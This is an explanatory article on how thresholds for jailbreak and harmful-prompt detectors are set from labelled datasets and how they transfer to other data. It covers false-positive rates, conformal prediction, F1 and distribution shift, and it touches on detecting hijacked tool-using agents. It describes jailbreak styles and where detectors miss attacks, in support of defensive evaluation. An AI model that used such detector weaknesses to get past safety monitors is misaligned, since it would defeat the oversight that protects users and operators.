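# How safety-detection thresholds depend on the data used to set them, and how well they transfer to other data

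## What is a safety-detection threshold, and what data is it set on?

A safety detector is a program that tries to identify harmful prompts sent to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Some harmful prompts ask openly for something dangerous. Others are jailbreaks, which use role-play, odd formatting or strings of nonsense to get a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Most detectors give each prompt a score and flag those that score above a threshold. People set the threshold by running the detector on example prompts already labeled safe or unsafe. The choice of examples matters because the same threshold can produce very different error rates on prompts from another source.

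### From prompt to decision

Suppose a user types "How do I kill a Python process?", a harmless programming question, and the detector gives it a score of 0.50. If the threshold is 0.55, the prompt goes on to the language model and the user gets an answer. If the threshold is 0.35, the same score causes the detector to flag the prompt. Depending on the operator's rules, the service may then refuse, ask the user to rephrase, or send the prompt to a human reviewer.

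Several kinds of detector produce these scores. A guard model is a separate model that classifies prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared 14 of them, including Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen Guard, in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. A model-internal detector uses the hidden states of the model it protects (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) or its gradients (the changes that training on the prompt would make to its weights). A perplexity filter measures how improbable the wording is according to a small language model, which helps against attacks that append nonsense strings but much less against attacks in fluent prose.

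### Counting the errors

The table shows an imaginary detector's scores for ten prompts, six safe and four unsafe, with its decisions at three possible thresholds.

| Prompt | Label | Score | Threshold 0.35 | Threshold 0.55 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for lentil soup | safe | 0.05 | pass | pass | pass |
| Summary of an encyclopedia article | safe | 0.10 | pass | pass | pass |
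| Love poem | safe | 0.15 | pass | pass | pass |
| Help with a spreadsheet formula | safe | 0.30 | pass | pass | pass |
| Politely worded request for a phishing email | unsafe | 0.40 | flag | pass | pass |
| How to kill a Python process | safe | 0.50 | flag | pass | pass |
| Weapon instructions framed as role-play | unsafe | 0.60 | flag | flag | pass |
| Murder scene for a crime novel | safe | 0.70 | flag | flag | pass |
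| Request for malware | unsafe | 0.80 | flag | flag | flag |
| Open request for bomb instructions | unsafe | 0.95 | flag | flag | flag |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe prompts that the detector flags. The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of unsafe prompts that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of unsafe prompts that it does not flag. The FPR and the detection rate together make up the operating point.

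| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 0.80 |
| 0.55 | 1 of 6 (17%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0 of 6 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 0.67 |

Raising the threshold from 0.35 to 0.75 removes both false alarms but lets half of the unsafe prompts through. No threshold avoids both kinds of error here, because the phishing request scores below two of the safe prompts.

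Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate: F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate). F1 depends on the mix of safe and unsafe prompts. If the detector received ten times as many safe prompts with the same spread of scores, the threshold of 0.55 would produce ten false alarms and three correct flags, and F1 would fall from 0.75 to 0.35, even though the false-positive rate and the detection rate would stay the same.

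AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores above a randomly chosen safe one. The table contains 24 pairs of one unsafe and one safe prompt, and the unsafe prompt scores higher in 21 of them, so AUROC is 0.875. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it does not measure how many unsafe prompts a particular threshold will catch. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's moderation tool on 10,327 safe and 376 unsafe prompts. Its AUROC was 0.905, but it flagged only 7.4% of the unsafe prompts because its threshold was far too high for them.

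A detector that outputs labels instead of numerical scores still has an operating point. Qwen Guard labels prompts as safe, unsafe or "controversial", and someone has to decide whether to count the controversial ones as unsafe. When Harsh and colleagues did so, the detection rate rose from 47% to 84% and precision dropped from 89% to 69%.

### Reference data and the calibration set

Labelled prompts can enter a detector at two points. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, a study of model-internal jailbreak detectors, keep them apart in their notation. They write the score of a prompt *x* as *s*(*x*; *R*), where *R* is the reference data, meaning the labelled examples built into the detector itself. The threshold then comes from a separate calibration set *C* of safe prompts and an FPR budget *α*, the false-positive rate the operator is aiming for:

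τ = the (1 − *α*) quantile of the scores *s*(*x*; *R*) for all *x* in *C*

The detector flags a prompt if its score exceeds a threshold, τ. With 200 safe calibration prompts and a false-positive limit of 5%, τ is set just below the ten highest scores. Some other rules for setting τ also use unsafe prompts.

For example, a detector called MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics) scores prompts using a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half safe and half unsafe. At each layer of the protected model, it checks how the safe and unsafe reference prompts mix among a new prompt's nearest neighbours, and it scores the prompt by how unusual that pattern is. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold separately, after scoring was defined, in one of their settings using 200 safe prompts that were not in the bank. Replacing those 200 calibration prompts would move the threshold without changing any scores, whereas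 replacing the bank can change every score, including those of the calibration prompts, so the threshold has to be recalculated. The training examples of a simple classifier are reference data in the same sense as the bank.

A perplexity filter has no such bank, but it still needs a threshold. The version that Zizzo and colleagues tested uses the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, and flags any prompt above it. On the test set described earlier, it caught 0.3% of the unsafe prompts. Its reported accuracy implies that it also flagged about 15% of the safe ones, which would mean that those prompts had higher perplexity than anything in AdvBench.

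In this literature, a score is also called "calibrated" if it works as a probability, so that 80% of the prompts scoring 0.8 are unsafe. Setting a threshold does not require this. If every score in the table above were halved, a threshold of 0.275 would flag exactly the prompts that 0.55 flags now, even though the original and halved scores could hardly both be accurate probabilities. The term "calibration set" refers only to the data used to set the threshold.

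A score's face value can mean little on unfamiliar text. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied Perspective, Google's tool for rating online comments, to prompts from a chatbot. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, it detected 2.7% of the toxic prompts in their test data. In an earlier trial, a threshold of roughly 0.04 had missed only one toxic prompt in 48. Toxic prompts generally scored higher, but the researchers found no threshold that separated toxic from non-toxic prompts well in any of the moderation tools they tried.

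### Where the labelled prompts come from

Prompts from real users are scarce in safety research. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that about half were hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them, and very few consisted of natural conversations with a language model. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 drew wholly or partly on older ones, so the same prompts can appear in a detector's reference data, calibration set and test set unless someone removes the overlap.

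**Curated instructions.** Dolly and Alpaca are the usual sources of safe prompts, although neither was created as a safety dataset. The software company Databricks collected Dolly in March and April 2023 to teach its language model to follow instructions. Its employees wrote more than 15,000 prompts and answers in eight task categories, and were told not to use generative AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, an open-source AI like ChatGPT for commercial use* (2023), the company ran the effort as a staff contest, with questions such as "Why do people like comedy movies?" Databricks knows of no obscenity in the data, but warns that the employees do not represent the wider population.

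To create *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) gave an OpenAI model 175 human-written examples and had it generate 52,000 more instructions. Their process did not include labelling the instructions for safety. Researchers who treat Dolly and Alpaca as safe are relying on where the prompts came from.

ToxicChat contains 10,166 prompts that people typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in spring 2023. Four researchers labelled the prompts but did not read them all. In the first round, 4,668 of 7,599 prompts were labelled safe because Perspective gave them a very low score. About 7% of the prompts in the finished dataset are toxic, and just under 2% are jailbreak attempts.

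WildChat is much larger, with about a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT, with no account needed, to people who agreed to the release of their conversations. They also compared WildChat's prompts with those in two curated datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. The average user turn is 296 tokens long in WildChat (a token is a word or a piece of one), 110 in Dolly and 20 in Alpaca. WildChat includes 68 languages, while the other two are only in English. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of WildChat's user turns, 0.01% of Alpaca's and practically none of Dolly's.

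WildChat's labels come from two automatic classifiers that often disagree. At least one flagged 10.46% of user turns, but both flagged only 3.73%. The researchers checked examples that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic. A "safe" subset selected with a single classifier will therefore contain some unsafe prompts, and a few of a detector's apparent false alarms on it may be correct. WildChat is also not a neutral sample of users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) raises the possibility that free access without a login attracted people who wanted to push the model towards prohibited content.

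Other datasets contain safe prompts that look dangerous, to test whether a detector or a model reacts to alarming words alone. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a safe prompt can resemble an unsafe one, such as "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" They added 200 unsafe counterparts with as few changes as possible, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person".

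Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the idea to produce 80,000 prompts. They had Mixtral, a lightly restricted language model, write harmful requests and then rewrite each one into five borderline but acceptable versions. Three other language models voted on each rewritten prompt, which entered the dataset if a majority judged it safe. This panel passed 16% of the prompts that experts had labelled unsafe. Because most of the rewritten prompts were safe before the vote, the researchers calculate that only about 2% of the prompts in the dataset are unsafe.

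**Harmful requests.** AdvBench, the best-known collection of unsafe requests, contains 520 harmful behaviours, some written by hand as seeds and the rest generated by an uncensored language model. Every entry counts as unsafe by design. *HarmBench* (2024) found only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench after removing near-duplicates. This repetition matters for jailbreak tests, because each attack needs a harmful request. Tehabsim and colleagues, for instance, took 520 of the 850 requests in one of their attack sets from AdvBench. A detection rate measured on hundreds of such prompts may therefore reflect only a few dozen distinct behaviours.

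Sometimes the label "unsafe" itself depends on a threshold. Harsh and colleagues built a benchmark mostly from text snippets with Perspective toxicity scores, and they labelled a snippet unsafe if its highest score exceeded 0.5. This threshold makes 55% of the benchmark unsafe. The share would have been 91% with a threshold of 0.3 and 25% with a threshold of 0.7.

### The same threshold on other prompts

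Tehabsim and colleagues set the MTK detector's threshold on 200 Dolly prompts to allow a false-positive rate of 5%, separately for each of four language models. For Llama-2, the false-positive rate on other Dolly prompts stayed close to 5%. With the same thresholds, the detector flagged more of the safe prompts from ToxicChat: 11.6% with Llama-3, 23.6% with Llama-2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral.

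## How do different rules turn the same labelled prompts into different thresholds?

Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold to match a false-positive rate they had chosen in advance. Other researchers keep a default of 0.5, minimise misses under a limit on false alarms, maximise F1, or use the highest score of any safe prompt as the threshold. These rules need different labels and can give very different thresholds on the same prompts.

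### Five rules

Many guard models are language models that reply with the word "safe" or "unsafe". Before replying, the model computes a number for each word, *u* for "unsafe" and *v* for "safe". *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a platform for filtering prompts, converts the two numbers into a score between 0 and 1:

score = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*v*))

The default threshold of 0.5 flags a prompt whenever "unsafe" is the more likely word, and it needs no labelled prompts. If the scores are accurate probabilities and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, 0.5 also produces the fewest errors on average. In practice it can be a poor choice. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that F1 peaked at around 0.1 for two common models, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B.

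The quantile rule, which Tehabsim and colleagues used, needs only safe prompts, and the threshold depends on the few that score highest. The threshold also depends on the model. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) set thresholds at the 90th percentile of safe scores and obtained 0.253 for LLaVA, 0.335 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.207 for CogVLM. The rule limits false alarms but does not control the detection rate. In a worked example in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a detector with a 10% limit on false alarms for online comments caught 70% of the toxic ones.

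A third rule looks for the fewest misses among the thresholds that respect a limit on false alarms:

minimise the miss rate at τ, subject to FPR at τ ≤ *α*

Raising a threshold can never reduce the number of misses, so for a fixed detector the rule picks the lowest threshold within the false-positive limit, which is the quantile threshold again. Unsafe prompts only make a difference if the rule also chooses between versions of the detector. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, used the rule this way for a detector that scores a prompt by the share of unsafe examples among its nearest neighbours. They tried many combinations of settings, found the lowest threshold with an FPR of at most 0.1% for each, and kept the combination with the fewest misses. Their limit allowed 14 false alarms among 14,292 safe text prompts, but only one among 1,000 safe image prompts.

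Sometimes no threshold meets the limit. Azov and colleagues found none for text prompts on SmolVLM2, a small model. The score was an average over three neighbours at each of 12 layers, so it could not exceed 1.0, and more than 0.1% of the safe prompts must have reached that maximum.

The F1 rule picks the threshold with the highest F1 on a set of safe and unsafe prompts. This threshold depends on how each group's scores are distributed and on how many prompts each group contains.

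Finally, the maximum rule sets τ at the highest score of any safe prompt. A single prompt then determines the threshold, so one unsafe prompt mislabelled as safe can push it above most attacks. This is a real risk when labels come from automatic classifiers, as WildChat's do. The perplexity filter described earlier, which *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) also tested, takes its maximum over unsafe prompts instead, which puts no limit on false alarms.

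### The rules on one set of scores

Suppose a detector scores 200 safe and 50 unsafe prompts. The table shows how many prompts score above each threshold. The last column shows what F1 would be with 2,000 safe prompts instead of 200, if their scores had the same distribution.

| Threshold | Safe prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts flagged | F1 | F1 with 2,000 safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 49 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
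| 0.2 | 40 | 47 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 44 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 36 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 30 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 25 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 19 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 6 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

With only these nine thresholds to choose from, the rules give the following results for the original 250 prompts.

| Rule | Labels needed | Threshold | FPR | Detection rate |
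|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | safe and unsafe | 0.3 | 11% | 88% |
| Quantile, 5% budget | safe | 0.4 | 5% | 72% |
| Fewest misses with FPR ≤ 5% | safe and unsafe | 0.4 | 5% | 72% |
| Default | none | 0.5 | 2.5% | 60% |
| Quantile, 1% budget | safe | 0.7 | 1% | 38% |
| Highest safe score | safe | 0.9 | 0% | 12% |

The detection rate ranges from 12% to 88%, although the detector and the prompts are the same throughout.

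Azov and colleagues made a similar comparison with a real detector, RCS-KCD, which measures how close a prompt lies to safe and unsafe examples inside the model. They applied two rules to the same validation data, and each rule selected a layer of the model as well as a threshold. Their own rule limits false alarms to 0.1%. The other rule, from the detector's designers, maximises 0.8 × balanced accuracy + 0.2 × F1, where balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of safe prompts that pass. On SmolVLM2, switching to the designers' rule raised the average F1 on the test set from 0.18 to 0.71, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 7% to 82% on text and from 1% to 89% on images. The higher F1 is weak evidence of a better detector, because 1,559 of the 2,619 test prompts were unsafe, so flagging every prompt would have scored 0.75. The test prompts came from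 different sources than the validation prompts, so the change of data also affected these rates.

### The sampling error of a quantile threshold

A threshold based on 200 prompts depends on which 200 the researchers happened to draw. To see how much, suppose that safe prompts come independently from a single source and that no two have the same score. For each calibration prompt, let *V* be the share of all safe prompts from the source that score higher. A threshold set at that prompt's score would have a false-positive rate of *V*.

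*V* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, since a random safe prompt has a 5% chance of being in the top 5%, a 10% chance of being in the top 10%, and so on. If the threshold sits at the *r*-th highest of *n* scores, its realised FPR is therefore the *r*-th smallest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1. For this number to equal *v*, *r* − 1 of the other numbers must be smaller and *n* − *r* must be larger. Its probability density is therefore proportional to

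*v*ʳ⁻¹ (1 − *v*)ⁿ⁻ʳ

This is the Beta distribution with parameters *r* and *n* + 1 − *r*. Its mean is *m* = *r* / (*n* + 1), and its standard deviation is √(*m*(1 − *m*) / (*n* + 2)). Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove a version that allows tied scores, which can only lower the false-positive rate.

The formula shows a small bias in the plain quantile rule. With 200 prompts and a 5% budget, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, so the mean FPR is 11/201, or 5.5%. With a 1% budget, the threshold is the third-highest score and the mean FPR is 1.5%, which is 1.5 times the budget. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for setting thresholds with guaranteed error rates, corrects this by using the rank *r* = (*n* + 1)*α*, rounded down. The table includes this correction.

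| Safe prompts | FPR budget | Threshold at | Distribution of realised FPR | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 10th-highest score | Beta(10, 191) | 1.5 points | 2.4% to 8.4% |
| 200 | 1% | 2nd-highest score | Beta(2, 199) | 0.7 points | 0.12% to 2.75% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 50th-highest score | Beta(50, 4951) | 0.14 points | 0.74% to 1.29% |

The relative error is roughly 1/√*r*, so the rank of the threshold matters more than the total number of prompts. *A Gentle Introduction* recommends about 1,000 calibration prompts because a 10% budget then usually produces a rate between 8% and 12%. With a 1% budget, though, 1,000 prompts leave a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points, almost a third of the budget.

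The maximum rule corresponds to *r* = 1, and its mean FPR is 1/(*n* + 1). *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reserved 80 safe inputs to validate part of its detector. A maximum over 80 inputs would give a mean FPR of 1.2%, with a one-in-twenty chance that the actual FPR exceeds 3.7%. With 5,000 inputs, the mean would be 0.02%. Collecting more safe inputs therefore raises the threshold on average, and the detector will usually catch fewer attacks.

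### What conformal prediction guarantees

With the corrected rank, the chance of flagging a new safe prompt is at most *α*. The proof only requires the calibration prompts and the new prompt to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. When all the scores are ranked together, the new prompt is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places. The detector flags it only if it lands in one of the top *r* places, which has probability *r* / (*n* + 1), no more than *α*. The argument works for any detector, however poor, as long as its reference data do not break the symmetry between calibration prompts and new ones.

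This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have drawn. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the guarantee controls only the mean of the realised FPR's Beta distribution, while the tail determines how often an unlucky sample gives a bad threshold. With 200 prompts and a 1% budget, the realised FPR has a 9% chance of being more than double the budget.

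An operator who wants more certainty can aim for a lower FPR. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to choose it when the prompts are independent draws from one source, a stronger condition than exchangeability. To be 95% sure of staying within 5%, an operator with 200 safe prompts would need to use the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth, which halves the average FPR to 2.5% but lets more attacks through. For a 1% limit, even the highest of 200 scores gives only 87% confidence, and reaching 95% requires at least 299 safe prompts.

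These calculations no longer apply when the new prompts come from a different source. If the calibration prompts come from Dolly and the new ones from chatbot users, the new prompts are no longer equally likely to take every place in the ranking. Users may write longer prompts or mention violence more often, for example, which could put their safe prompts near the top. The realised FPR is the share of users' safe prompts that score above τ, and the Dolly scores place no limit on it. Sampling error cannot explain a result such as the 23.6% that Tehabsim and colleagues measured on ToxicChat with Llama-2. Adding more Dolly prompts would not help, because it would only locate Dolly's 95th percentile more precisely.

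### Why the F1-maximising threshold moves

F1 can also be written as twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flagged prompts plus the number of unsafe prompts. Suppose that lowering the threshold slightly flags one more prompt, which has a probability *p* of being unsafe. On average, the top of the fraction grows by 2*p* and the bottom grows by 1. F1 therefore rises if 2*p* is greater than the current F1, or in other words if

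*p* > F1 / 2

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that the threshold that maximizes F1 is the point where *p* equals half of the highest achievable F1. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold equals half the best F1, so it can never exceed 0.5.

In the invented data, the best F1 is 0.76, so prompts are worth flagging if more than 38% of those with similar scores are unsafe. Between 0.3 and 0.4 there are 8 unsafe prompts and 12 safe ones, a share of 40%. Between 0.2 and 0.3 the share is only 14%, so the threshold is 0.3. With ten times as many safe prompts, the best F1 drops to 0.48 and the required share to 24%. But the unsafe share at each score drops even further, to 20% between 0.5 and 0.6 and 38% between 0.6 and 0.7, so the threshold rises to 0.6. The detection rate falls from 88% to 50%, although the detector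 and the spread of scores within each group are unchanged. A threshold tuned for F1 on a test set that is one-fifth unsafe will therefore be unsuitable for traffic in which attacks are rare.

Whether the rule flags a prompt can depend on the other prompts in the set. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% probability. The rule flags it if every other item has a lower probability. If all the others are at 50%, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is half that, about 1/3, so the rule doesn't flag the item. If a detector gives every prompt the same score, the rule flags them all.

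The result also gives a rough check on whether published scores are accurate probabilities. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, F1 peaks at a threshold near 0.1, so if the scores were accurate probabilities, the best F1 would be only about 0.2. More likely, the two guard models give low scores to many unsafe prompts. *SelfGuard* (2026), which detects jailbreaks in images and text, reports its best F1 at a threshold of about 0.45. Its F1 at 0.40 was 0.93, so its peak is close to what the formula predicts for accurate probabilities.

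When a detector separates the two groups well, many thresholds may give nearly the same F1. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), a detector of malicious speech, uses a threshold of 0.2, chosen by maximising F1 on validation data. On the test data, thresholds of 0.2 and 0.35 produced exactly the same error rates. The choice between them would matter only if new recordings scored between the two values.

### Combining several signals

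Some detectors compute several scores and flag a prompt if any of them exceeds its threshold. If each of *k* scores has a false-positive rate of *α*, the combined rate is at most *kα*, a limit called the union bound. The combined rate is lower when several scores flag the same safe prompt, because adding the individual rates counts that prompt more than once. With three scores at 5% each, the combined rate is 15% if they flag entirely different safe prompts, 14.3% if they are independent and 5% if they always flag the same ones. Twenty independent scores at 5% each would flag 64% of safe prompts.

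*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combines three signals in this way. Diffusion language models fill in a reply over many passes instead of writing it from left to right. One signal compares the probabilities of refusing and complying before the first pass, and the other two track how quickly the model's predictions change afterwards. With each signal at a 5% FPR, the combined FPR was about 14%.

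The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which limits each signal to an FPR of *α*/*k*. For a total of 5%, Bach and colleagues limited each of their three signals to 1.67% and measured a combined FPR of 5.1%. The small excess may come from rounding, since 1.67% of their 450 safe prompts is 7.5 prompts. The correction reduced the detection rate. On a model called Dream-7B, the detector caught at least 78% of every type of attack with each signal at 5%, but only 56% of one type, DIJA, with the correction. Lower limits also require more calibration data. With 200 safe prompts and a total limit of 1%, each of three signals would be limited to 0.33%, and none of the 200 scores would be a high enough threshold to guarantee that limit.

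A detector can avoid dividing its false-positive budget among the signals by merging them into one score before setting the threshold. Bach and colleagues put the three signals on a common scale, took the largest value for each prompt, and applied the quantile rule once. At a 10% FPR, this raised detection of an attack called PAD on the model LLaDA-8B only from 28.7% to 29.5%. A weighted combination learned from safe and unsafe examples reached 56.5%. On Dream-7B, however, the learned combination caught 78% of PAD attacks, while the "or" rule caught 91%.

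## When the data change, what fails: the ranking, the meaning of the score or the threshold?

A detector can fail on new data in three ways. The ranking may fail, so that unsafe prompts no longer score higher than safe ones. The scores may stop matching the actual probability that a prompt is unsafe. Or the ranking may hold, but the old threshold may be too high or too low for the new scores. An operator can fix this third problem by moving the threshold, but no threshold helps if safe and unsafe prompts get the same scores.

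### A worked example

Suppose the scores of safe prompts follow a normal curve with mean 0, and those of unsafe prompts a normal curve with mean 3. Both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the safe prompts and 91% of the unsafe ones. The gap between a random unsafe score and a random safe one is also normal, with mean 3 and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the chance that this gap is positive:

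AUROC = Φ(3 / √2) = 0.98

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*.

Suppose the detector moves to a service where safe prompts contain more alarming words, which raises their mean score to 0.9. The old threshold now flags 23% of safe prompts, although AUROC falls only to Φ(2.1 / √2), or 0.93. Raising the threshold to 2.545 brings the false-positive rate back to 5%, but the detection rate drops from 91% to 68%. The table compares this case with other changes.

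| Change | AUROC | FPR at 1.645 | Detection at 1.645 | Threshold for 5% FPR | Detection at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 5% | 91% | 1.645 | 91% |
| Safe mean rises to 0.9 | 0.93 | 23% | 91% | 2.545 | 68% |
| Unsafe mean falls to 2.1 | 0.93 | 5% | 68% | 1.645 | 68% |
| Both means rise by 0.9 | 0.98 | 23% | 99% | 2.545 | 91% |
| Unsafe mean falls to 0 | 0.50 | 5% | 5% | 1.645 | 5% |
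| Only the share of unsafe prompts changes | 0.98 | 5% | 91% | 1.645 | 91% |

If both means rise by 0.9, the ranking is unchanged and a new threshold restores both original rates. If the unsafe mean instead falls to 2.1, AUROC is again 0.93, but the false-positive rate stays at 5%. Only missed attacks increase, and an operator cannot count those without labelled examples. The false-positive rate would still be 5% even if the safe and unsafe score distributions coincided, making the ranking no better than chance.

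A small drop in AUROC can also mean a large drop in detection. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including those that flag half of the safe prompts, but an operator who can flag at most 5% of safe prompts can only use thresholds near the top of the safe prompts' scores. In the example, a 0.05 drop in AUROC lowers detection by more than 20 percentage points at that 5% limit.

Reading a score as a probability requires knowing how common unsafe prompts are. With the original two curves, the odds that a prompt with score *s* is unsafe are

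odds = (share unsafe / share safe) × exp(3*s* − 4.5)

If half of all prompts are unsafe, a prompt scoring 1.645 has a 61% chance of being unsafe. If only 1% are unsafe, the chance is 1.5%, even though the false-positive rate, detection rate and AUROC are unchanged. A change in the safe prompts also changes what a score means. If half of all prompts are unsafe but the mean score of the safe prompts moves to 0.9, a prompt scoring 1.645 has a 35% chance of being unsafe.

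### A new mix or new prompts

A change in the share of unsafe prompts is easy to confuse with a change in the prompts themselves. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) covers AI agents that use tools such as email and payment services. Records of the agents' tool calls are used to detect whether an attacker's hidden instructions have taken over an agent. One detector, with an AUROC of 0.879, flagged 77% of the hijacked sessions and 19% of the others at a threshold fixed on training data.

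About half of the test sessions were hijacked, so roughly 80% of the flags were correct. To find the precision when attacks are rarer, Abbasi and colleagues kept both rates fixed and changed only the share of attacks, *π*:

precision = *π* × TPR / (*π* × TPR + (1 − *π*) × FPR)

With 2% of sessions hijacked, precision is 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every attack detected. This assumes that the hijacked and harmless sessions themselves stay the same. If the harmless sessions change, so does the false-positive rate. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives.

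Without labels, an operator may not be able to tell which change has happened. In the example with normal curves, raising the share of unsafe prompts from 1% to 20% increases the share of flagged prompts from 6% to 22%. Keeping the unsafe share at 1% but raising the mean score of safe prompts to 0.9 increases the flagged share to 23%. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) presents a monitor that compares recent scores with a fixed reference sample, and notes that its alarm responds to a changed mix as well as to changed wording.

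F1 has the same weakness. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) compared ways of predicting disease from tables of patient data. The test population had more positive cases than the source population. On diabetes data, one method appeared to raise F1 by 0.089 at a fixed threshold of 0.5, but the advantage disappeared when the baseline's threshold was also set using source data.

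### An audit on shifted prompts

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures ranking, score calibration and threshold transfer separately. The detector inserts three learned vectors into the system part of a prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, then measures how strongly the model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, respond to them. XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, turns these measurements into a score between 0 and 1 that estimates harmful intent, not whether an attack would succeed.

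Luo and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset built for safety training, and kept 774 safe and 2,671 unsafe prompts for testing. They also tested it on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak-style prompts, and on paraphrased, translated and encoded versions of the BeaverTails test prompts. The table gives the results for the changes that preserve meaning, except for a Japanese translation, which is discussed below.

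| Test data | AUROC | Calibration error | F1, frozen threshold | F1, relocated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| English round trip | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

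Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual share of unsafe prompts among those with similar scores. The frozen threshold is always 0.5, and the relocated threshold comes from a labelled sample of the new data. In the English round trip, the prompts were translated out of English and back.

Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings, because F1 at the frozen threshold fell more than AUROC did. On WildJailbreak, F1 dropped by 0.37 and AUROC by 0.14. But these drops aren't directly comparable, because the two measures have different scales and AUROC can understate the damage at strict thresholds. Moving the threshold is a more direct test. This raised F1 by 0.105 on WildJailbreak, 0.061 on French and 0.035 on paraphrases, but slightly lowered it on Chinese. F1 on these four sets was still 0.17 to 0.27 below its value on BeaverTails. A misplaced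 threshold therefore explains the smaller part of the loss. The rest came from weaker ranking and, on WildJailbreak, from a different share of unsafe prompts.

To isolate the effect of the share of unsafe prompts, the researchers reweighted every dataset so that safe and unsafe prompts counted equally. AUROC stayed the same because it doesn't depend on that share. The calibration error on WildJailbreak fell from 0.366 to 0.149, so the share accounted for more than half of it. The best threshold for the reweighted BeaverTails data transferred almost perfectly to WildJailbreak, with an F1 of 0.790 compared with 0.796 for an oracle threshold, the best possible using WildJailbreak's own labels. Part of the improvement in transfer may come from replacing 0.5 with a better source threshold.

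Other detectors did worse in the same test. Of the six scores, the one with the largest gap in F1 between the source and oracle thresholds had an AUROC of 0.784. Its F1 was 0.420 at the source threshold and 0.725 at the oracle threshold. The reweighting had already equalised the shares, so this gap reflects a change in the scores themselves.

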